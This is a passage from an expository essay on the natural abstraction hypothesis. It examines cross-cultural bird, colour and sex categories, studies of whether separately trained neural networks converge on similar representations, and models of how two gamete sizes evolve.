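Villagers' and scientists' categories may match because both follow real divisions among birds, or because people notice the same likenesses with human eyes. To separate these explanations, Wilson and Kemp tried to predict which pairs of birds share a name. If names follow descent, family trees built with DNA should predict best, because they describe the birds' descent most accurately. But the 1974 checklist, whose compilers relied mainly on visible features and behaviour, predicted shared names better in all three languages.

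Adding body measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions again. The little eagle and the whistling kite belong to different families on the 1974 checklist but have a similar build. Including the measurements raised the predicted chance that they share an Anindilyakwa name from 0.39 to 0.66. A later preprint with the same title extends the analysis to seven languages and reaches the same conclusion.

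Wilson and Kemp think their results favour the explanation based on human perception. That conclusion seems too strong, because a bird's beak and wings are as real as its ancestry and affect how it feeds and flies. Folk names seem to follow a pattern in birds' bodies that overlaps heavily, but not completely, with the pattern of descent. Buttonquails, for example, look like quails but are not closely related to them. Folk names have occasionally recorded a real distinction before scientists recognised it. The Iban of Borneo had long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, but Western botanists treated them as one until a recent genetic study.

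### Where cultures disagree

Agreement is weaker for broader categories. Anindilyakwa has no word for "bird", and its speakers group birds with bats and most kinds of insects in a category of winged creatures.

The best-known case is the cassowary, a bird that can grow as tall as a person. In 1967 the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer asked why the Karam of the New Guinea highlands don't class it as a bird. According to the birdwatching blog A Passarinhóloga, the Karam called cassowaries their siblings and cousins when they were in the forest, and Bulmer concluded that this bond explained the classification. The cassowary is also unusual among birds, as it can't fly and its feathers look like coarse hair. But the Karam still recognised it as a distinct kind of animal, and disagreed with zoologists only about the larger group it belongs to.

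Other supposed universals concern the form of names. Si's *The question of universals in ethnobiological nomenclature* examines how people construct generic plant and animal names in 22 languages of mainland Southeast Asia, where some of the key naming rules are known to fail. These failures are a problem for theories of naming, but two peoples can construct names differently and still apply them to the same species.

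People also sort living things by sound, smell and use. Stringer reports that the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea classify birds by appearance, but also divide them by sound into seven groups, including birds that whistle and birds that weep. One category in Cherokee consists of 14 species of strong-smelling plants from four botanical families. The Kayapó of Brazil distinguish 56 kinds of bee, partly by the shape of their nests and partly by how much honey they make and how good it is. Speakers of Tzeltal in Mexico classify the caterpillars of butterflies and moths by their uses.

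Stringer points out that the American students could not have come up with most of these groups, because museum skins don't show a bird's song or habitat. He thinks the shared visual classification and the local ones exist side by side. The same is true in English, where a gardener can call a plant both a dandelion and a weed. In *Birds and Words*, a study of Zapotec names, Abbott and Kemp found that how often people meet a bird had some effect on how they classify it, though how similar birds look is probably more important.

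None of this is a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows people to have other categories as well. The species categories usually do better on the first test above. We can predict a plant's leaves, flowers, seeds and chemistry from its species, but much less from a strong smell alone.

Vocabulary can also make people's concepts look more different than they are. In *Do words reveal concepts?*, researchers asked speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese to name the movements in videos of people moving in various ways and judge how similar they were. The languages divide up walking and running differently, but when the researchers pooled the answers, the names and the similarity judgements converged on a structure that no single language's words would have suggested. Pooling tends to smooth out real differences between groups, so this result is suggestive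 but not decisive.

### Why colour words agree

When objects form separate clusters, an efficient vocabulary can have one category for each cluster. Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, imagines a world whose objects differ in two features, such as length and weight, and form four separate clusters of equal size. An agent has to store what it observes as accurately as possible while using as little memory as possible. If it can use two bits for each object, enough for four signals, its best scheme is to use one signal for each cluster. Other agents with the same memory limit and aim would have reason to use the same four categories.

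Colours don't form clusters like these, but languages with no historical connection often have colour words that cover similar ranges. The main evidence comes from the World Color Survey, in which researchers asked speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies to name 330 coloured chips. These languages have between 3 and 17 major colour words.

One explanation, the information-bottleneck account, treats a vocabulary as a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. A speaker sees a colour, forms a slightly blurred impression of it and chooses a word. The listener then tries to reconstruct that impression from the word. The complexity of the vocabulary is the number of bits that the words carry about the speaker's impression. Its accuracy is the number of bits that they carry about the colour itself. The most efficient vocabulary makes this quantity as small as possible:

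complexity − β × accuracy

The number β is the weight given to accuracy. When it is zero, the best vocabulary uses one word for all colours, which takes no effort but gives the listener no information. As β increases, finer distinctions become worthwhile. If all 330 chips were equally likely, giving each its own word would require about 8.4 bits per chip. Much of that would be wasted, because people's impressions of neighbouring chips overlap.

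Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, compared this account with an older one from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. He proposed that natural categories are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, for example, so is every shade between them. Colour categories in real languages are nearly convex, but Imel and Zaslavsky wanted to know whether convexity explains where people draw the boundaries.

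They shifted each language's map of colour words around the range of hues, one step at a time, to make 39 alternative versions. These have the same number of categories in the same arrangement, but different boundaries. The real system was more efficient than its shifted versions in 93% of the languages, but more convex than all of them in only 13%.

Imel and Zaslavsky also generated 971,525 perfectly convex ways to divide the chips, and many of them were very inefficient. An efficient category also doesn't have to be convex. Suppose we only need to tell a friend whether to walk straight (forward or backward) or to turn left or right. "Straight" then covers two opposite directions but neither of the directions between them.

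The shifting test is informative only because hues aren't perfectly interchangeable. If they were, every shifted version would be equally efficient. Human colour vision separates some shades better than others, and people need to talk about some colours more often. An animal with different colour receptors would probably need different boundaries. What people need to talk about also varies between groups. Imel and Zaslavsky cite evidence that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow.

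The account lets β differ from one language to another, so it doesn't predict whether a language will have 3 colour words or 17. But it does explain, by shared senses and needs alone, why unrelated peoples agree about colours even though the spectrum has no gaps. If cultures also agree about sex, then, their agreement can't by itself establish that there is a gap between female and male.

### Words for female and male

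Words for women and men are at least very widespread. The anthropologist Donald Brown, who compiled a list of human universals from ethnographic reports, wrote in 1991 that every society's terms for the sexes are basically twofold, even where there are three or four terms. The linguists Cliff Goddard and Anna Wierzbicka argued in 2014 that words meaning "men" and "women" exist in all or nearly all languages. Both claims are based on well-described societies and languages. Nobody has checked all of the roughly 7,000 living languages, so there may be exceptions.

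A language's grammar is a poor guide to whether its speakers recognise the sexes. Of the 257 languages the linguist Greville Corbett lists in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, 145 have no grammatical gender and 84 have a gender system based on sex. Finnish and Turkish each use a single pronoun for "he" and "she", but both have ordinary words for "woman" and "man".

Many languages also have words for the sexes of animals. The Nage, who live on the Indonesian island of Flores, have two sets of these terms, which together cover every kind of animal they name. They use one set for most mammals. The other set, *lalu* (male) and *susu* (female), applies to birds, bats, reptiles, amphibians, fish, insects and porcupines.

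The Nage vocabulary suggests that people expect the division between male and female, which they know from pigs and chickens, to hold for much less familiar animals. That goes beyond what they need for breeding livestock. The vocabulary doesn't prove that anyone has observed the difference in every species, since a Nage speaker may not know how to tell a male beetle from a female one.

Not every extra word refers to another sex. Stringer mentions "gelding", the English word for a castrated male horse. Horse breeders use it alongside "stallion" and "mare" because castrated horses behave differently and can't breed, but they don't think horses have three sexes. To find out how many reproductive types people recognise, we have to know what their words mean as well as count them.

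### Did Europeans once believe in only one sex?

The historian Thomas Laqueur argued in *Making Sex* (1990) that the idea of two fundamentally different sexes is fairly recent. He claimed that from antiquity until the eighteenth century, educated Europeans mostly thought in terms of one sex and regarded a woman as a less perfect man, whose body had too little heat to push the genitals outward. The second-century Greek physician Galen asked his readers to imagine a man's genitals turned inside the body, where they would correspond to a woman's. Anatomists used the same word for testicles and ovaries. Laqueur thinks physicians began to describe women and men as opposites mainly because of political changes rather than new discoveries.

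Helen King, a historian of ancient medicine, disputed this in *The One-Sex Body on Trial* (2013), arguing that one-sex and two-sex ideas coexisted from antiquity onward. The Hippocratic treatises on women's diseases, written long before Galen, describe women's flesh as loose and spongy, so that it absorbs more fluid than men's. Sixteenth-century physicians revived these texts to argue that women needed their own branch of medicine. The historian Michael Stolberg showed in 2003 that some anatomists around 1600 already described differences between female and male skeletons. This evidence of two-sex thinking before the eighteenth century makes it hard to accept that one model simply replaced the other.

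Even if Laqueur were right, he would have shown only that physicians changed how they explained the difference between women and men. Galen's followers knew that only women became pregnant. Five centuries before Galen, Aristotle defined a female animal as one that generates within itself and a male as one that generates in another. This definition refers to two reproductive roles and applies to many species.

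Laqueur's history is still relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the one-sex model, the latent variable is heat, and women and men differ in how much they have. In the two-sex model, the latent variable has two distinct values. People who agree about which individuals are female can therefore disagree about what makes them female, and their agreement doesn't settle which explanation is right.

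### Yoruba society and third genders

In *The Invention of Women* (1997), the Nigerian sociologist Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí argued that the Yoruba of Oyo, in what is now Nigeria, had no social category of women before colonisation. Seniority, which depended on relative age, mattered much more to a person's standing. Yoruba words for siblings distinguish older from younger rather than brother from sister, and the pronouns don't mark sex. In her view, colonial officials and Western scholars imposed a gender hierarchy on Yoruba society.

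But Yoruba does have the words *obìnrin* and *ọkùnrin*, which dictionaries translate as "woman" and "man". Oyěwùmí translates them as anatomical female and anatomical male, and says the words refer to reproductive differences without implying that either group ranks above the other. So she accepts that the Yoruba recognised two reproductive types but denies that they built their social order on them. The philosopher Bibi Bakare-Yusuf questioned this denial in 2003. She argued that a lack of gendered pronouns doesn't prove that women and men had equal power, and that a system of seniority can conceal other inequalities.

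Some societies have more than two gender categories. In Samoa, *fa'afafine* ("in the manner of a woman") are people classed as male at birth who live partly or wholly in feminine roles. The Bugis of Sulawesi, Indonesia, traditionally recognise five genders: women, men, female-bodied people who take on masculine roles, male-bodied people who take on feminine roles, and *bissu*, ritual specialists who combine female and male elements.

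The Samoan word makes sense only to someone who already has the concept of a woman, and the Bugis categories likewise refer to female and male bodies and roles. Both cases are evidence that societies can give very different social meanings to the same reproductive types and can have more than two roles.

A defender of third genders could reply that this analysis forces a modern Western distinction between sex and gender onto people who don't use it. Many hijras in South Asia, for example, describe themselves as neither men nor women by nature, and would reject being described as men playing a role. Their view of themselves is a good reason not to treat their category as less real than the other two. But it is a claim about what kind of person someone is, and it doesn't involve a third way of reproducing.

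A few categories are based on unusual bodies. In parts of the Dominican Republic and among the Simbari of New Guinea, people have a name for children who look like girls at birth but develop male characteristics at puberty. Villagers in both places had noticed, without laboratory tests, that the usual markers of sex sometimes don't match.

Cultures broadly agree that there are two reproductive types, but colour words are a reason to be cautious about this agreement. Every society depends on births, and people who keep livestock have to know which animals to breed. Societies might all need words for female and male for these reasons alone. Observers are also less independent here than when they name birds, because they belong to the species they are describing and have bodies of the same types.

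People can test whether the distinction between female and male works. A herder who keeps only males by mistake will have no calves the next year, however much the herder needs them. By contrast, someone who draws an unusual line between blue and green may confuse listeners, but no later event will show that the colours themselves divide somewhere else.

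## Do separately trained neural networks form the same categories?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights. It doesn't need to eat or breed livestock, so it differs from people in any culture. If networks with different designs and training data form the same categories, shared human needs can't be the direct reason.

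A neural network converts a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. The list at a particular layer is the network's internal representation of that input. It may contain several thousand numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space. Yudkowsky's space of traits, described earlier, works in much the same way, except that he arranged the birds by how similar they seem to people. A network's arrangement comes from its training, so nobody has to choose the distances in advance.

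### Three ways to compare two networks

Comparing two networks number by number is useless, because the third number in one has no reason to correspond to the third in the other. Researchers often check instead whether both networks place the same items near one another. They show both networks the same collection, list each item's k nearest neighbours in each space, and calculate the overlap:

score = average over all items of (neighbours that appear on both lists ÷ k)

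A score of 1 means the lists always match. With 1,024 items and k = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, since each list contains about 1% of the other items. To compare a vision network with a language model, researchers give photographs to the vision network and their captions to the language model.

This score does not measure how close the neighbours are. Two networks can have the same ten photographs nearest to a picture of a dog even if one puts them very close and the other puts them far away. The score also depends on what else is in the collection, because a poor match counts as a near neighbour when nothing better is available. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole table of similarities between items. They reflect distance, but a few broad divisions can dominate the result.

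Another approach is to map one network's space onto the other's. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another with a simple connecting layer, a technique known as stitching. The combined network still worked well, although one half had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes a related method that represents each item by its similarity to a set of reference items, so two networks with different coordinates can produce matching descriptions.

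Successful stitching can suggest that two networks agree when their representations have little in common. In 2025 Smith and colleagues stitched together networks that had learned entirely different tasks. This works because the later layers only need each class of input to be mapped to a suitable region of the representation space, whatever features the earlier layers used to tell the classes apart.

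The most demanding way to compare networks is to match their individual features. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks, which they called Rosetta neurons. But one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network can spread a single concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Even when their features don't match, two networks may hold the same information, because the same information can be divided into features in more than one way.

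*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the alignment measured by similarity scores may be spurious correlation, and that to know what a representation is about, we have to look at how the whole system uses it.

### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data, training goals and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as the shadows that the prisoners see instead of real objects.

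Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two networks shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

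They expect convergence because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best ones. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. In addition, they worked out what would happen in an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, and under some mild conditions, the similarity between its representations of observations a and b approaches:

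log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. If each occurs 1% of the time, they would occur together 0.01% of the time by chance. If they instead occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio in the brackets is 50, so the network places them close together.

Now suppose one network learns from pictures of the events and another from descriptions, and every event has exactly one picture and one description. The probabilities are then the same for both networks, so their similarities must match too. The argument doesn't apply when pictures and descriptions carry different information. Huh and colleagues concede that perhaps no description can fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

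They also tested the idea on colours, making one map from the colours that occur together in images and others from language models. All the maps roughly matched how people perceive colours. But the spectrum has no gaps, so the maps shared an arrangement of colours rather than a set of categories.

Later evidence for convergence comes from text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. In 2025 Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one such model's points into another's without showing it any passage encoded by both, so it had to rely on the overall shape of each model's cloud of points. For the best pairs of models, the translated points had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means exactly the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

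In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) used sparse autoencoders to rewrite networks' representations as features. These features often matched better between images and text than the original representations did. Language models' representations also matched better for common words than for rare ones, which suggests that some of the mismatch comes from a shortage of data.

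Researchers have also compared networks with people, often by presenting three objects and asking for the odd one out. Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million of these choices from large AI models, covering 1,854 objects. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, many easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. But Mahner and colleagues (2025) found that vision networks relied more than people did on how objects look and less on what they are. Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models reproduced people's broad categories but were much worse at finer judgements, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

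### Corrected and larger comparisons

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. CKA, one such score, tends to be higher when the lists of numbers it compares are longer. Networks with more layers are also more likely to score high by chance, because researchers usually report only the best-matching pair of layers.

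To correct for both effects, they paired the images with the wrong captions at random, searched for the best layers again, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that random pairings would rarely exceed:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues set the result to zero if the observed score was below the threshold. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

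*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow and that networks also converge on large-scale structure. The researchers connected all the items in each space with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. The trees of vision and language networks generally overlapped more as the networks grew, even after the correction. The agreement weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match as well.

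*From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenges both conclusions. About 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees revealed little more than the nearest-neighbour score. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The correlation stayed positive when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. They tested only three sizes, too few for a firm result, but the example is enough to leave open whether networks converge on an overall layout.

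The original collection also had only 1,024 images, so the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car might be any other vehicle. In a larger collection, a vision network may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car in a different pose. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million images, and the score between vision and language models for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding items doesn't necessarily destroy agreement.

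However, the score hardly changed when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items, about 150,000 out of 15 million. Shi and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, and that this explains at least part of the fall. The two groups differ in emphasis, but their measurements are consistent with each other. Vision and language networks agree about which items are broadly similar, but not about which are each item's closest neighbours.

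Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions caused the disagreement. They used an AI model to write longer captions for a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Agreement improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision networks. The correlation between vision and language was 0.79 for the average positions of the classes, compared with 0.94 for the vision networks that agreed least. Within single classes, agreement between vision and language was 77–85% of the level between vision networks. Koepke and colleagues say there is no fine-grained alignment, but on these figures it appears to be weaker rather than absent.

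Evidence is mixed on whether better language models match vision networks more closely. When Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia images, the trend did not continue among the newest models when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were too short and noisy. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with alignment, perhaps because it depends less on knowledge of the visible world.

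| Comparison | Collection | Neighbours shared out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated networks | 1,024 items | 0.1 |
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 items | 1.35 |
| Vision and language, web captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million items | 0.08 |
| Vision and language, cleaner captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 items | more than 3 for the best pairs |
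| Two networks for the same type of input (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 items | about 5 |

For the natural abstraction hypothesis, agreement about broad kinds matters more than agreement about which of two photographs of a car is closer to a third. These results fit Wentworth's expectation that minds will agree on clusters but not on their exact edges. However, a high neighbour score doesn't require gaps between clusters. If items were spread evenly along a line, two networks could agree on every item's neighbours without forming any categories.

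### Same outputs, different representations

Two networks can give identical outputs and still arrange their inputs differently. Suppose one network represents three items as the points A (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, 2), and outputs the sum of the two coordinates. A second network multiplies the first coordinate by ten, then divides it by ten again when it calculates the output. The two networks give the same output for every input, but A's nearest neighbour is B in the first and C in the second, because B has moved to (10, 0).

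Shi and colleagues studied this problem in linear autoencoders, very simple networks that learn to reproduce their input from an internal code. They trained pairs from different random starting points and set strict standards for agreement. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs agreed on neighbours or distances, however many examples they learned from. When training included weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples.

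More realistic networks agreed better. Shi and colleagues trained networks to classify small images and predicted that pairs trained without weight decay would not reliably agree on which images were neighbours. With 250,000 training images, all 96 of these pairs agreed. The networks in a pair still differed more in their distances between images than in their outputs, and weight decay removed this extra difference.

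Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used standard training to produce others that drew the same pictures. The bred networks tended to have separate, sensible controls for parts of the picture, while the trained ones had broken up and tangled the same information. Networks with identical outputs therefore don't necessarily form similar concepts, and how a network learns can affect its concepts as much as what it learns to do.

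Features are even less stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one test with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both versions. The language model was the same each time, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders and not from what the model had learned. This makes features weak evidence for either side. If two networks' features don't match, the autoencoders may be the cause, and a feature that appears in both may be one of several equally good ways to divide up the same activity. Bangachev and colleagues' result can still hold, because whole sets of features can group the same items together even if the individual features differ.

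### Are the networks independent witnesses?

The main objection to all the evidence for convergence is that the networks' training data comes from much the same human sources. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and vision networks learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take and share. A photographer who puts a dog in the middle of the frame has already picked it out from the grass behind it, and someone who adds the caption "dog" picks it out again. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough reason to expect agreement about broad categories. Comparisons with human judgements have the same weakness, since language models are trained on many human descriptions of the objects being judged.

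The networks' designs and training are similar too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Shi and colleagues' results show how much these similarities can matter, because whether their networks agreed reliably or not at all depended on a single common setting, weight decay.

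Supporters can point out that some of the vision networks never saw any text. DINOv2, which appears in most of these studies, learned from images without captions or labels, yet its neighbours overlap with those of language models far more than expected by chance. This answers only part of the objection, because the choice of images could still have carried human categories into its training.

A better reply is that the shared data also reflects a shared world. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement among minds that observe the same environment, so testing it requires some overlap in what they observe. People photograph dogs partly because dogs are distinct from grass. But this reply leaves open how much of the agreement comes from such differences in the world and how much comes from people's choices about what to photograph.

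The early layers of many vision networks learn to detect edges at particular angles, as cells in animals' visual systems do. This is probably the best example of independent convergence, because animals don't share the networks' training data. However, detecting edges is much simpler than having a concept such as "tree", and edges may just be the most efficient way to describe almost any natural image.

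The existing evidence therefore supports only the claim that networks trained on human-made data by current methods tend to form similar broad groupings. It is much weaker evidence about minds with different senses, data and ways of learning.

### A cleaner test

A more independent test would start with data that people had not selected item by item. Researchers could place cameras at random points, aim them in random directions and leave them running, then train one network on the images and another on sonar recordings from the same places. People would still have built the instruments and chosen their resolution, but nobody would have framed the images around particular objects, such as dogs. Researchers would match the recordings by time and place only to compare the finished networks, not to train them.

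They would also need to vary the design, the training goal and the training procedure separately, with several random starts for each combination. Otherwise, a shared setting such as weight decay could produce the agreement on its own. Each comparison should count the same proportion of the collection as neighbours, and include random pairings as well as pairs of networks that take the same type of input.

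A useful control would be to train networks on two versions of a simulated world, one where objects fall into separate groups and one where they vary smoothly. If the networks formed the same groups in both, the cause would have to be their training, not the structure of the world. Researchers should write down their predictions before they start. Shi and colleagues did this for many of their experiments, which is why we know that several of their predictions failed.

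The final step would be to test categories directly by applying unsupervised clustering, which looks for groups without using labels, to each network's representations and checking whether the groups match. Researchers could then test whether the groups predict traits that neither network observed, such as an animal's diet or bone structure. Networks trained to detect sex in body images or brain scans don't pass this kind of test just by being accurate, because their training labels already specify the two groups.

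## Why does the division into female and male recur across species?

It matters where biologists get the labels "female" and "male", because a label supplied in advance can't show that a category was discovered. Biologists apply these labels to animals with almost no sexual anatomy in common, so the labels don't come from human anatomy. For example, male seahorses carry the young in a pouch, and in *Neotrogla*, a genus of cave insects from Brazil, the female inserts a penis-like organ into the male to collect his sperm.

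### A definition based on gametes

Biologists define the sexes by their gametes, the cells that fuse to form a new individual. In many species gametes come in two sizes, which biologists call anisogamy. Females produce the large ones (eggs) and males the small ones (sperm). Griffiths (2021) argues in *What are biological sexes?* that biologists need this definition before they can use any other marker of sex.

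The mechanism that determines sex varies between species. In most mammals, females have two matching sex chromosomes and males have two different ones, but in birds it is the other way round. In an unfamiliar species where some animals had matching sex chromosomes and others didn't, a geneticist couldn't tell which were female without knowing which made the eggs. Saltwater crocodiles have no sex chromosomes. Their eggs produce males if the nest stays between 30 and 33 °C, and females if it is warmer or cooler.

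Visible traits have the same problem. Incubating the eggs is a good sign of a female in some species and of a male in others. Griffiths concludes that chromosomes and anatomy are clues to sex, each valid for one species or group of species.

Some gender scholars think the reasoning is circular, because scientists must already know who counts as a man before they can look for male genes. Griffiths accepts that this may be a fair criticism of some medical practices, but it doesn't apply to earthworms, which have no gender roles for a biologist to copy. The biologist Joan Roughgarden, a critic of the standard theory of how the sexes evolved, uses the same gamete-based definition.

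The definition leaves out most living things. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, and many yeasts fuse two gametes of equal size. Some species have hundreds of mating types, which are genetic markers that determine which gametes can fuse. Biologists need separate concepts for mating type and sex because certain fungi have both mating types and two sizes of gamete, and whether two of these fungi can reproduce depends on both. Newspapers sometimes report hundreds of mating types as hundreds of sexes.

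Anisogamy, the production of gametes of two sizes, seems to have evolved many times. A passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *apparent independent evolution of binary sex many times* (2025) lists eleven groups in which it arose, including animals, brown algae, red algae, diatoms and the green algae from which land plants descend. These repeated origins suggest that something regularly produces anisogamy, whereas a pattern inherited from one ancestor might have been a single accident.

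### How two sizes of gamete evolve

Early explanations relied on benefits to the population as a whole. In 1932 Hans Kalmus suggested that having two sizes of gamete leads to more fusions overall. Another proposal, which Bell (1978) attributes to Michael Ghiselin, was that gametes divide the labour, with eggs providing food and sperm providing movement. Neither idea explains why a parent that made an unusual kind of gamete would leave more offspring than its neighbours.

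In 1972 Geoff Parker, Robin Baker and Vic Smith proposed an explanation based on individual parents. In their model, sea creatures release their gametes into the water at the same time, and the gametes fuse in pairs at random. Every parent has the same amount of material and can make many small gametes or a few large ones. The fertilised cell, or zygote, is as heavy as the two gametes together, and heavier zygotes survive better.

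Suppose each parent has 100 units of material and makes 10 gametes of mass 10, so every zygote has a mass of 20. A mutant appears that makes 100 gametes of mass 1. While it is rare, nearly all of its gametes fuse with ordinary ones, forming zygotes of mass 11. The mutant has ten times as many zygotes as its neighbours, so it leaves more surviving offspring if a zygote of mass 11 is more than a tenth as likely to survive as one of mass 20.

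Suppose a zygote's chance of surviving is its mass squared, divided by 1,000. That gives 40% for a mass of 20 and 12.1% for a mass of 11, so the mutant has 12.1 surviving offspring while its neighbours have 4. As small gametes spread, they meet one another more often, and the resulting zygotes, with a mass of 2, have only a 0.4% chance of surviving. The advantage is gone by the time half of the parents make small gametes.

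The table shows how many surviving offspring a parent can expect at that point. The parents making gametes of mass 5 and mass 20 are new mutants, still too rare to affect the others.

| Gametes the parent makes | Surviving offspring |
|---|---|
| 100 of mass 1 | 1.46 |
| 20 of mass 5 | 1.06 |
| 10 of mass 10 | 1.46 |
| 5 of mass 20 | 2.41 |

The parent with medium-sized gametes does worst. It makes too few to compete for the large ones, and each is too small to give a zygote much chance of survival when it fuses with a tiny one. The parent with the largest gametes does best, because most gametes in the water now contribute almost nothing to a zygote, and its zygotes can survive even so. Selection therefore pushes the two sizes further apart. Under this simple rule the large gametes would keep growing, but survival levels off because a zygote's chance of surviving can't exceed 100%.

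The original residents had 4 surviving offspring each, and individuals of both common types now have 1.46 each. Small gametes spread even though they made the population less productive, so a benefit to the population can't explain their spread here.

Parker describes the model's development in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*. His first calculations failed to produce two sexes because he had allowed too narrow a range of gamete sizes, and Smith suggested widening it. Years later Parker noticed an error in the published simulations, which had made fusions between unequal gametes half as likely as they should have been. Rerunning them with the correct probabilities changed the numbers slightly but left the conclusions intact.

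### When equal gametes are stable

The model doesn't predict two sexes everywhere. Lehtonen (2021), in *The Legacy of Parker, Baker and Smith 1972*, finds an exact solution to a later version by Michael Bulmer and Parker, which allows gametes as well as zygotes to die. It also assumes that the population already has two mating types, and that each type's gametes fuse only with the other's. A parent's success is:

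success = (M ÷ x) × e^(−α/x) × e^(−β/(x + y))

M is the amount of resources the parent puts into gametes, x is the size of its gametes, and y is the size of the other type's. The first term is the number of gametes the parent makes. The second is the chance that a gamete survives to fuse, and the third is the chance that the zygote survives. α measures how much small size reduces a gamete's chance of survival, and β does the same for a zygote.

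If β is no more than four times α, both types end up with gametes of size α + β/4. If β is larger than that, equal gametes are unstable and the two sizes become:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4α/β))

With α set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| β | Larger gamete | Smaller gamete | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 98 |

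The ratio grows smoothly from 1. Other researchers had tested the theory assuming the ratio must jump straight to 3 or more, but Lehtonen shows that the jump came from an approximation in the earlier solution.

*The evolution of sexes*, which tests the theory, suggests that α and β were probably about equal in the ancestors of species with two gamete sizes, and that β rose later. A likely reason is multicellularity. A single-celled organism can feed itself almost at once, whereas an embryo needs supplies to build a body before it can feed itself.

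Evidence from living species partly supports this. In 1974 Nancy Knowlton found that among volvocine algae, which range from single cells to colonies of thousands, species with bigger colonies tend to have more unequal gametes. Parker admits that the pattern is less clear in other algae, and that some species don't fit. A few volvocine algae produce gametes in a range of sizes, so cell biology doesn't rule out having more than two sizes.

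James Randerson and Laurence Hurst objected in 2001 that the theory needs the unusual assumption that a zygote's survival rises more than in proportion to its size. If survival is proportional to size raised to the power h, the simplest version of the model does require h to be greater than 1 (the example above used 2). But Lehtonen argues that this assumption is natural over part of the size range, because a zygote below some minimum size will almost certainly die. He also shows that h can be lower if making small gametes wastes material. If a parent loses about 13% of its material each time it divides its cells in two, any h above 0.83 is enough.

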